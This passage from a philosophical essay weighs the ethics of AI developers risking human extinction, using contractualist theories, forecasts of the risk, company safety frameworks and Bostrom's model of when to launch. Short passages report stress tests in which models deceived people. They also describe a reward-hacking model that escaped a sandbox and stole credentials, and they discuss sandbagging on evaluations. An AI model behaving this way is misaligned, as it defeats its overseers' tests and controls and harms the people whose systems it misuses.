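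His distinction does not settle the case of AI. If a trained system's goals already determine whether it will cause a catastrophe, everyone is either doomed or safe before its release. But the government in Dust knows that someone is doomed, whereas a developer does not know whether anyone is. Even if we accept that ignorance should not weaken a complaint, we still have to decide how to treat a complaint that may not exist.

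Ex post contractualists cannot simply take the victim's side when there may be no victim, as in Guns. Steuwer suggests ranking the people in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, and then discounting the complaint at each rank by the chance that the person at that rank comes to no harm. In Guns, the worst-off Californian, whoever that turns out to be, has a 63% chance of dying, the second worst-off has a 26% chance, and the third has an 8% chance. The chances across all ranks add up to one expected death.

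Ex post contractualists could also naturally say that risks with the same expected number of deaths are equally hard to justify, because a death is no less bad for the person who dies if others die too. Steuwer calls this principle Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. It implies that Wheel, Guns and Gas are equally hard to justify.

Gas shows that they cannot accept both ideas. Everyone in California lives or dies together, so each person has the same one-in-forty-million chance of death. Even the strongest complaint, discounted by that probability, is trivial compared with the loss of Bob's leg. The view that protected one unknown Californian in Wheel therefore permits the government to risk all forty million lives in Gas.

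### Eight billion people and one chance in a million

Suppose a company is considering two AI systems. The first occasionally gives fatal medical advice, which exposes each of the world's eight billion people to an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. The expected death toll is 8,000, and the actual toll will almost certainly be between 7,700 and 8,300. The second system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and will otherwise do no harm. Its expected death toll is also 8,000, but almost certainly nobody will die.

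On the ex ante view, the systems do not differ, because each person's prospects are the same under both. Someone with forty years left to live loses about 21 minutes of life on average, and a fairly small benefit to each person would justify either release. Frick's vaccine argument does not depend on the children's outcomes being independent. It would work just as well if Vaccine 2 had a 0.1% chance of failing for all million children at once.

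An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints rank by rank will treat the two systems differently. With the first system, whoever ends up worst off is practically certain to die, and so is whoever ranks seven-thousandth. Their complaints are almost as strong as complaints against certain death, so the company could justify releasing the system only by preventing a comparable loss. With the second system, the strongest complaint is against a one-in-a-million chance of death. If either system would cure one man's lifelong blindness, the ex post view would permit releasing the second to cure him, but not the first. The view is therefore more permissive about a gamble with human extinction than about a product that will kill one person in a million.

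On the ex post view, the number of people exposed matters only when their risks are independent. Steuwer describes a chemical that would save every Californian from losing a little finger but would give each an independent one-in-forty-million chance of death. Someone in the state would more likely than not die, so the ex post view forbids using the chemical. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the chance that anyone would die is just over 1%, which may be low enough to permit it. If every county is about that size, each may use the chemical on its own, though the state may not use it everywhere. Steuwer calls this absurd, since every resident faces the same prospect either way. When everyone would die together, the size of the population doesn't affect the strongest complaint, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is as easy to justify as the same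 chance of killing one, if the alternative is to do nothing.

Many estimates of the danger from AI are far above one in a million. A 1% chance of catastrophe would shorten the life expectancy of someone with forty years left by 146 days, the same as the taxi jump. That gives them a serious complaint, but a man who will stay blind for life has a stronger one, and a woman who will die without an AI-designed drug has an even stronger one. If contractualists compare these complaints one by one, they seem bound to accept 80 million expected deaths to save her.

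They can resist this by giving more weight to complaints against being killed than against not being saved, as believers in constraints normally do. If killing someone is 100 times as hard to justify as failing to save someone, each person's complaint against a 1% risk is about as strong as the woman's, and the number of people at risk can break the tie. But if the risk is one in a million, the same factor makes each person's complaint only a ten-thousandth as strong as hers, so the company could still impose that risk on everyone to save one person.

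Some contractualists, including Steuwer, also allow limited aggregation, which means adding up complaints only when they are close enough in strength to the complaint on the other side. Limited aggregation would rule out a company taking a 1% risk of catastrophe to spare someone a few months of illness, because eight billion people would have complaints of similar strength. It would not clearly rule out taking that risk to save a life, since 146 days may be too little to count against a death.

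### Whether the ex post view can avoid this result

One response is to multiply the discounted complaint by the number of people who have it. Eight billion complaints against a one-in-a-million chance of death would then weigh as much as 8,000 deaths, and the two AI systems would again be on a par. But Steuwer points out that the same method would also multiply the World Cup viewers' annoyance, so with enough viewers Jones would have to stay where he is.

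A contractualist might answer that even a tiny risk of death is a different kind of complaint from annoyance, so that we may add up the risks but not the annoyances. Steuwer objects that ex ante contractualists could say the same, so the ex post view would lose much of its advantage, and that this answer gives small risks too much importance. Suppose you could save either of two people, but saving the first requires an ambulance that has a minute chance of hitting somebody. If small risks of death always counted as serious, you would have to save the second person, but Steuwer thinks you should be free to save either.

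A better option may be to give up the idea that equal expected deaths call for equal treatment. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that ex post contractualists should give it up regardless. Contractualism is about what people can justify to actual individuals. In Wheel we know that an actual person will die, even if we don't know who, while in Gas we don't know whether anyone will. According to Zameska, a complaint we know somebody will have should take priority over one that nobody may have. This removes the inconsistency but accepts the leniency. The more likely a risk is to harm nobody, the less the complaints against it count, and an extinction gamble is the extreme case because it puts all the deaths into one unlikely outcome.

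Suikkanen's theory never discounts a death that actually happens, so if the second AI system kills everyone, each person has a full complaint against dying. But somebody has to decide about the system before knowing whether this will happen. Suikkanen therefore judges general principles, using probabilities based on how often people come to harm under them. These frequencies exist for car accidents and vaccines. But human extinction can happen only once, and anyone who looks back on a principle that permits such gambles will have seen it cause no deaths.

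The remaining option is to let something other than individual complaints decide. Frick does this when the numbers are large. If there are a thousand other miners instead of a hundred, rescuing Jones would result in about twenty deaths, and Frick thinks the company should probably pay for the safety work instead. He grants that his version of contractualism cannot explain this and says that people's well-being in general must count too. Steuwer similarly compares contractualism to a moderate constraint, which can be overridden when enough is at stake. In *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, John (2014) reaches the related conclusion that the ex ante view identifies important considerations but may not be a complete ethics of risk.

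If around twenty expected deaths are enough to override the complaint of one trapped miner, then 8,000 are more than enough to override the complaint of one blind man. This gives the right result for both AI systems, and it applies equally to the ex ante and ex post views. Rüger objects that a theory that allows such overrides explains little, since its defenders can invoke one whenever they dislike its verdict. The objection is fair even when the theory needs overrides for only a few awkward cases. It is stronger here because the theory needs one for the largest risk there is, and the judgement that the gamble is wrong comes from the general concern for well-being that contractualism was meant to limit.

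The dispute between the two views continues, and Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses both as viable. But which view is right matters less for a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Steuwer shows that when everyone lives or dies together, discounting each person's complaint by her own risk gives the same result as discounting the complaints rank by rank.

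### What individual complaints leave out

If an AI system killed everyone, the people who would have lived afterwards would never exist. Contractualists have trouble counting this as a loss, because a complaint must belong to somebody, and someone who never exists has no life that could go worse. Zameska holds that only actual people, not merely possible ones, can provide the reasons that contractualism requires.

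The theory still covers some people born after the release. A catastrophe twenty years later would kill children who were not yet alive when the company acted. They would be actual people with lives to lose, and a contractualist can count their complaints without knowing who they will be. Only the people whom the catastrophe prevents from existing have no complaint.

Imagine one AI disaster that kills everyone and another that spares ten thousand people on remote islands, whose descendants eventually repopulate the world. For someone who counts only individual complaints, the difference is ten thousand deaths, which is tiny beside eight billion. Many people think the difference is enormous, because human history continues only in the second case. A contractualist who breaks ties by counting people would prefer the second disaster because it kills fewer of them, but that reason seems to leave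 out most of what matters.

The complaints of people alive today can reflect some of what would be lost if humanity ended. A woman who dies with everyone else loses more than a woman who dies alone, since her children die too and nobody will finish her work or remember her. James notes that Scanlon allows impersonal values to strengthen personal complaints, so the value of what environmental damage destroys can strengthen someone's objection to it. James also suggests that people have a personal interest in what kind of society they live in. If so, each person could object to the end of humanity as well as to her own death.

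These additions strengthen each person's complaint against catastrophe, but the contractualist still has to multiply it by the probability. Even if dying with everyone else were ten times as bad as dying alone, a one-in-a-million chance of it would be no worse for each person than a one-in-100,000 chance of dying alone. Each person's loss is also the same whether humanity would otherwise have lasted another century or another million years, unless people alive today care about the difference.

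Scanlon's theory covers only the part of morality that concerns what people owe to one another, and it allows that destroying something valuable can be wrong even if it wrongs nobody. A contractualist can therefore say that risking the end of humanity is wrong both because the people put at risk have a complaint and because humanity is valuable. But the theory has no method for weighing the second reason against the complaint of a dying patient whom a faster release would save.

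## Which probability counts and how low it must be

To apply the four positions to AI, we need some idea of how probable a catastrophe is, and "probability" can mean several things. Suppose the man with the revolver has spun the cylinder and believes, for no good reason, that the gun is jammed. The objective chance that the gun will fire depends on the state of the world, not on what anyone knows. It is already close to 0 or 1, because the bullet is either in line with the barrel or it isn't. His evidence supports a probability of one in six, while his own belief puts it near zero.

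The three probabilities can also differ for an AI system. Once a company has trained it, the objective chance of a catastrophe may already be very low or very high. The test results might support a probability of 3%, while the chief executive privately puts it at 0.1% or 20%.

A risk threshold has to apply to the probability that the evidence supports. If it applied to objective chance, the man would do nothing wrong whenever the chamber was empty, and a developer could not find out whether it was breaking the ban. If it applied to belief, a developer could escape the ban by being optimistic. The multiplicative model must also use the probability that the evidence supports, as Lazar says. But he also thinks that taking a bigger risk shows more disrespect, and disrespect depends on what a person believes she is doing. Beliefs can therefore give the constraint more weight, though they don't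 change the probability.

Defenders of a right against risk differ in what kind of probability they need, if any. Someone who thinks that a risk is itself a harm needs something like objective chance, because a risk that only reflects ignorance doesn't seem to make anyone worse off. McCarthy's right can use probability based on the evidence, and Maheshwari and Nyholm's complaint about domination hardly needs a probability. Contractualists also disagree about which probability counts. Frick judges risks by the prospects people have given the evidence, while Steuwer discounts a complaint for improbability only if the outcome is a matter of objective chance.

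The probability also depends on whose evidence is used. A company's staff have seen models that nobody outside has seen, so the company can't rely on what the public knows. It also can't rely only on the evidence it already has, because then it could keep the probability down by not running tests.

Finally, most forecasts cover everything that every company might build, but a developer needs to assess the risk from its own actions. A constraint against killing concerns what a person's own act may do, so the developer needs the probability that its own system will kill people, even if a rival's system would otherwise have killed them. A consequentialist needs the developer's effect on the total risk, which could be small or even negative. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made both kinds of judgment about Anthropic. Before he joined the company, he wrote that it has a serious chance of causing,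 or playing an important role in, human extinction or disempowerment. He also wrote that he expects it to do more good than harm.

### Recent estimates

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

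Press coverage soon changed what the number meant. According to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the "whistleblower" forecast that everyone had a more than 10% chance of being killed by 2030. This seems to combine Coxon's date with Hubinger's figure, which covers the years to 2036. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that the estimate was Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from present models low.

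Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been giving such estimates for longer. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his estimate as 10–25%. That September, an interviewer asked him for his "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he said he hated the term but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. The table compares these estimates with Carlsmith's, one by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament.

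| Who | When | Outcome | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Amodei | June 2025 | AI destroys humanity | No date given | 10–25% |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No date given | 25% |
| Carlsmith | November 2025 | AI destroys the entire future of the human species | No date given | Double digits |
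| Hinton | Reported September 2026 | AI causes human extinction | No date given | 10–20% |
| AI experts (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Expert forecasters (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |

These figures are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and time spans. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include a future in which AI took control and left people alive, which would be a disaster but would not break a constraint against killing. The Irish Times reports that the expert forecasters who put extinction at 0.38% gave 2.1% for an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity. Time spans also matter. Spread evenly over ten years, Hubinger's 10% is about 1% a year. The forecasters' 0.38%, spread over the 78 years to 2100, is about 0.005% a year, some two hundred times lower.

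Amodei has since stopped giving a single figure. He told CNN in September 2026, as NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports, that talk of a 10% chance sounds like a roll of the dice. He would rather say that the risk is very low if the industry and governments take the right path and higher than 10% if they take the wrong one. He has a point, because a developer deciding what to do needs the probability of catastrophe given each of its options, and an overall forecast already includes a guess about which option it will choose. But a developer should still estimate the risk of the path it is on. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and is not clearly on track to have one.

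### Whether the estimates have any basis

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such numbers. They first argued this in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In September 2026 they republished it with a new preface, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and said that today's estimates are no more rigorous.

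Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but extinction caused by AI resembles nothing that has happened before. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they use physics and observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often a very large one should occur. Nobody has such a theory of how AI will develop or whether people will keep control of it. The third is to rely on forecasters' judgement. In the 2022 tournament the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, although the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer. They conclude that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models"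 that make their hunches better than other people's.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either in judging their estimate of a very small risk. If one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%, the second will overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. But it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure from their scores which forecaster was better. Under the logarithmic rule, there is also no limit to the penalty for giving a probability of zero to something that then happens, so it is safer to guess high. People who worry about AI are also more likely to study its dangers.

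*a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let others check who is usually right. That is a good reason to forecast AI progress, since those forecasts can be checked within a year or two, but it gives little support to forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to check them if extinction happened.

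Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive that nobody can defend an estimate of 10% over one of 5%, and a believer in constraints should not rely much on the difference. But their argument counts equally against a confident low estimate, because if nobody's hunch is better than anyone else's, neither is a developer's hunch that the danger is negligible. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford who also thinks the forecasts show that people are "clueless", still told readers of her book that the lowest estimates were probably closest. That may be a sensible judgement, but it is also an estimate of the probability.

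There is also some evidence of danger, though not enough to estimate a probability. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's researchers have seen models deceive people in stress tests. In one experiment, a model whose training let it exploit flaws in its reward system broke out of a simulated sandbox and stole credentials to complete its task. These controlled tests don't show that present systems could kill anyone, but they give reason to treat the danger as more than a bare possibility.

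### Blame for a risk one believes in

A man who puts what he believes is poison in a colleague's coffee deserves blame even if it turns out to be sugar. Similarly, suppose Hubinger and Amodei are wrong and the evidence supports a risk of one in a million. If a company's leaders believed the risk of killing everyone was 10% and went ahead for the sake of the product, they would still have shown what they were willing to do. Lazar's reasoning about Allie and the demolition gives a rough measure of this willingness. Someone who goes ahead believing the risk is 10% values not killing people at no more than ten times what they hope to gain.

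So the developers' own estimates matter morally even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are worthless as forecasts. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* they complain that people in the public debate treat the warnings as either true or insincere, and hardly ever consider that they might be sincere but wrong. Blame depends on whether the warnings are sincere. Someone who exaggerates the danger to advertise a product is guilty of deceit, but not of knowingly gambling with people's lives.

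How much blame follows depends on the details. Hubinger's figure is about future systems, so it has little bearing on the decision to release a present one. A researcher's estimate is also not automatically his employer's, though Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher quoted by Axios, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Many of these people also believe that their own work makes the outcome better. Carlsmith thinks that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence now appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. A person who acts on the belief that his work improves the outcome is not indifferent to the people he endangers, whether or not that belief is a good enough reason.

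A low estimate doesn't always excuse a developer. If Allie had decided that the building was empty because she wanted to finish early, her belief would do little to excuse her. It would also be a mistake to blame only people who state a high figure in public, because that would give them another reason to keep quiet. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers already choose their words to sound sensible in the press and express fear in private.

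### Who has to show what

Suppose the evidence supports only a range from 0.1% to 10%, and the risk threshold is 1%. An absolutist could permit the release unless the whole range lies above 1%, or forbid it unless the whole range lies below 1%. The comparison with criminal courts, on which defenders of a threshold base much of their case, favours the stricter rule. A court that can't tell whether the defendant is guilty has to acquit him, because the burden of proof is on the party that wants to do the harm.

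Häggström takes this view of AI and thinks developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that a system's risk is small before they deploy it. Narayanan and Kapoor put a burden of justification on governments that restrict AI. Restrictions have drawbacks for people, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

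These two demands are compatible, because one is about what a company may do and the other is about what a state may force it to do. But the principle behind the second seems to support the first. The belief that a new system is safe enough is also controversial, and reasonable people reject it. If the state may not restrict a company's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief, it is hard to see why the company may risk other people's lives on one.

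People should have to show that an activity is safe only if there is some positive reason to think it dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what readers would do if the pair predicted an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. The sensible response is to ask for evidence, and nobody has to stop anything until some arrives. If a bare assertion were enough, the problem of paralysis would return, since anyone can assert that anything might end the world. With AI, the reasons for concern include an account of how the harm could happen, experiments in which models have misbehaved, and builders who say they are afraid. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and that the more detailed stories of extinction often are not. Her criticism is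 fair when applied to confident predictions, but it is weaker against someone who only asks for assurance before the risk is taken.

How well a person must support a probability also depends on what she proposes to do. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. His *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) estimates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives on average. The 0.1% is a supposition, but that hardly matters, because studying a danger puts nobody at risk. Someone who proposes to release a system that might kill people needs a better basis for her probability.

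Developers probably can't provide one at the moment. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that people kept finding new abilities in leading models for months after their release. Testing also relies on the model not deceiving the testers, which is part of what the tests are supposed to establish. The burden amounts to a ban for as long as developers can't meet it.

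Some developers reply that they can't learn to make a dangerous system safe without building it. A syndicated article carried by NDTV compares such a system to a spacecraft, which engineers can study on the ground but can't fully test without going to space. But the first passengers on a spacecraft are volunteers, and everyone else survives if it explodes. The reply fits weak systems, whose failures people can survive and learn from, better than it fits the first system strong enough to kill everyone.

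### How low is low enough

Häggström discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls his "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction he would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson sets his at 2%, which amounts to 160 million expected deaths. He defends it by weighing risks against benefits, without appealing to any constraint. Humanity faces many other dangers, and he thinks the hope that AI will save us from them is worth a 2% risk. The multiplicative model happens to give the same 2% ceiling if killing counts fifty times as much as saving and AI would save everyone alive. If AI would save fewer people, a believer in constraints who shared Nagel's intuition about fifty lives would have to set a lower limit.

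Häggström declines to name the highest risk he would accept, except to say that it is far below the present danger, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. Even a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone alive means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product, but he won't rule out such a risk on that ground alone. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss resembles Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven should outweigh everything else, and decision theorists still disagree about when such calculations can be trusted. The expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk rises to ten billion lives if one includes the 10<sup>16</sup> people who Bostrom estimates could live on Earth in future. Häggström thinks it unnecessary to bring in future people when those alive today are in danger.

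Suppose someone set a much stricter limit of 0.001% per century, or about one in ten million a year. Aaronson's 2%, spread over a century, would be two thousand times as high. Someone who rejects moral constraints and only weighs harms and benefits could also accept a limit this low, if she thought little would be lost by waiting for safer systems.

Nuclear regulators have long worked with numbers of this size. Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbour's risk of dying in other accidents, or about one in two million a year for each plant. The goal compares the new risk with dangers that people already live with, so it rests on neither a constraint nor a cost-benefit analysis. Everyone on Earth is a neighbour of a system that could kill everyone, and Hubinger's estimate of over 1%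 a year is at least twenty thousand times the nuclear limit. Axios notes that people inside an AI company can use 10% to mean that they are very uncertain, but that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. Uncertainty is a poor defence, since engineers who were that unsure about a reactor could not get permission to run it.

Unlike these limits, the best-known precedent concerns a single act. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and three of them studied the problem. According to Häggström, they found this very unlikely but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The report he cites is dated 1946, so its last sentence is not direct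 evidence of what the people in charge had read when they went ahead, though he is right that they could not be certain.

Physicists now know that the test could not have ignited the atmosphere. The objective probability was zero, and if that were the one that counts, nobody could criticize the decision for risking ignition. Judged by the evidence of the time, the test was permissible only if the remaining doubt was small enough. In his account, Häggström mentions no figure for how small it had to be. An AI developer has to make a similar decision without a theory for calculating the risk, which the physicists had.

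### What the companies' frameworks measure

The leading AI companies have written rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's rules, the 2023 Preparedness Framework. Under this framework, OpenAI tests a model in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. The model is rated from low to critical in each area, and its highest rating determines what OpenAI may do with it. Anthropic and Google have similar frameworks, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

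Such levels describe what a model can do and don't set a tolerable probability of catastrophe, so a company can follow its framework without ever deciding how large a risk of killing everyone it would accept. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests a reason to prefer this approach, since testers can observe whether a model breaks into a computer but can't observe a 1% chance of extinction. Choosing a level still involves a judgement about risk, because whoever allows a model to be sold at one level but not the next accepts whatever danger remains at the lower level. A believer in constraints will want to know how large the company thinks that danger is.

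The capability tests also leave much uncertain. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating and gathering resources on its own, and that further research was needed. Häggström likens this to the Manhattan Project's report. A low score is also weak evidence of safety if the model could have been sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability during tests. Häggström adds that in a later update of the framework, OpenAI listed sandbagging as something to look into, but not yet as something it tests for.

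## Whether the deaths that AI might prevent can justify the risk

A developer accused of risking everyone's life can answer that about 170,000 people already die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease. If advanced AI could save many of them, refusing to build it would also lead to deaths.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this answer in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He did much to draw attention to the danger of human extinction from AI, and he still takes it seriously. But he thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, because humanity resembles a patient with severe heart disease who might die on the operating table but will soon die without the operation. In response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Bostrom says that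 everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

### How much risk longer lives could justify

Bostrom supposes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could hold everyone's annual chance of death at about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). If launching immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it gives each person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years on average, which exceeds 40 years if *x* is below about 97%.

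The limit depends heavily on how much life AI would add. If it added only 20 years, people would have 60 years instead of 40, and the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be about 67%.

The limit also depends on whether a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. In some versions of the model, Bostrom discounts the future by 3% a year, which alone cuts the limit from 97% to about 44%. People may also dislike gambling with their lives. He notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. If we add an estimate of risk aversion that he takes from health economics, the limit falls to about 35%, though nobody knows how well that estimate of risk aversion applies to lives of 1,400 years.

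Even 33% is far above the 2% Aaronson would accept. If the only options were to launch now or never, and only the lifespans of people alive today mattered, this argument would be hard to reject.

### Now, later or never

A heart patient can also wait for a better surgeon, if his heart will hold out. Bostrom models the same choice for AI by supposing that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of other causes. If the risk starts at 50% and that share is a tenth, launching at once gives people an average of 700 more years of life, far more than the 40 they would have without AI. But waiting 9.4 years gives them about 910, because the risk has fallen to 19% by then.

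The next table uses results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to show the best delay at the same rate of progress.

| Assumptions | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% annual discount | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount, and life after launch is twice as good | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years |
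| 3% discount, life twice as good, and risk aversion | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Long delays are worthwhile only if the starting risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. If research achieves nothing, waiting is usually pointless, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. So he favours building such a system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

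However, the model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years of life, it gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year. The real figure is 62 million, or about 0.8% of the population, because most people are not yet old. If every year of life counts equally and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, launching at once is best in the model whenever the risk is below about 19%. With the real death rate, the cut-off is about 6%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns readers not to fixate on its specific numbers, but at a risk of 10%, correcting the death rate changes the recommendation from launching now to waiting.

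For a company deciding whether to release a system, the fair comparison is usually with releasing it later and more safely, because the company can wait. The 97% figure counts only against the view that superintelligence should never exist, which few people hold. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay.

A developer also can't justify the risk by counting lives that a safer method would save. Narrower AI systems or ordinary medical research might slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that slower ageing would change the calculation a great deal. He thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years.

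Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire. It could push the work towards less careful developers or the military, enforcing it could require an oppressive state, and a temporary ban could become permanent. These are good reasons for governments to design a ban carefully, but they are much weaker objections to a voluntary pause by a company that is ahead of its rivals. Bostrom finds that kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends when a competitor catches up, though he thinks the leading company is now only a few months ahead.

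### The young and the old

People differ widely from the average of 40 years left. If AI would add 20 years to whatever a person has left, someone with *L* years left breaks even at a risk of 20/(*L* + 20). Someone with 60 years left should therefore accept a risk of at most 25%, while someone with 5 years left could accept 80%. If AI would give everyone 1,400 years, the two limits would be almost the same, at about 96% and 99.6%.

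Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are secure and content. For the poor, this assumes that the treatments would reach them, and the paper leaves aside most questions about who would share in the benefits. Someone with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 33% if they were certain to gain another 20 years, but at most 20% if they had only an even chance of gaining them.

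The choice of baseline matters even more than age. Suppose a company can release a system now, with a 10% chance of killing everyone, or in ten years, with a 1% chance. If the release goes well, everyone then alive gains 20 years of life. For simplicity, assume the man would otherwise live exactly 5 more years and the woman exactly 60.

| Average years left | No release | Release now | Release in ten years |
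|---|---|---|---|
| Man with 5 years left | 5 | 22.5 | 5 |
| Woman with 60 years left | 60 | 72 | 79.3 |

Compared with no release, both of them gain from a release now. Compared with waiting, he gains 17.5 years and she loses 7.3.

If complaints depend only on each person's prospects, as ex ante contractualists think, his complaint against waiting is stronger than hers against an early release. Many more people are in her position, since only about 8% of the population would die in ten years at the present rate, but these contractualists don't add up different people's complaints. So a theory designed to protect individuals from the majority seems to imply that the company should endanger nearly everyone for the sake of those who will die soonest. Ex ante contractualists can avoid this only by treating being killed as worse than not being saved.

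Giving priority to people who are worse off may also seem to support building AI quickly. Bostrom argues that the old and the sick are worse off because they have less time left. On the opposite view, a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which AI might remove. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

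This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that life after seventy has little value. But one can reject that view and still think it is worse to die at ten than at eighty. Bostrom assigns priority according to how people would fare without superintelligence. If superintelligence kills everyone, though, the children who die will have had the shortest lives. Someone who cares most about whoever ends up worst off therefore has a reason to protect children first, even if older people have to wait longer for superintelligence.

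### Causing deaths and allowing them

The calculation counts a death caused by AI the same as a death from old age. Most deontologists would treat them differently, because a company that holds back a system allows deaths rather than causing them.

The multiplicative model can include this difference by weighting each year of life that a killing takes away several times as heavily as a year that AI adds. Suppose this factor is *k*, people have 40 years left, and AI would add *g* years. The launch is then permissible only if (1 − *x*) × *g* is greater than *k* × 40 × *x*. The highest permissible risks are as follows.

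| Factor | AI would give people 1,400 years | AI would add 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 0.05% |

With a factor of 100, the limit was 1% when only lives saved were counted. The limit of 25% is much higher because the calculation behind it also includes centuries of extra life. A deontologist could doubt that extending already long lives can justify killing in the way that saving people from early death can. With a more ordinary gain of 20 years, the constraint lowers the limit to 0.5%.

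The weight given to causing a death rather than allowing one has an even larger effect on the choice between building AI now and building it later. A year's delay would allow at most 62 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would prevent 80 million expected deaths caused by AI. If the two kinds of death count equally, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. If causing a death counts 100 times as much as allowing one, a reduction of about 0.008 percentage points, or one in 13,000, is enough.

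Bostrom's surgical analogy suggests an objection to using any such factor. In Transplant, the healthy patient dies so that other people can live, whereas a heart surgeon endangers the same person she is trying to save. Nobody thinks the surgeon should count a death on the operating table as 100 times worse than a death from untreated heart disease. If the same people stand to gain and lose from AI, it is unclear why its developers should weight deaths that way.

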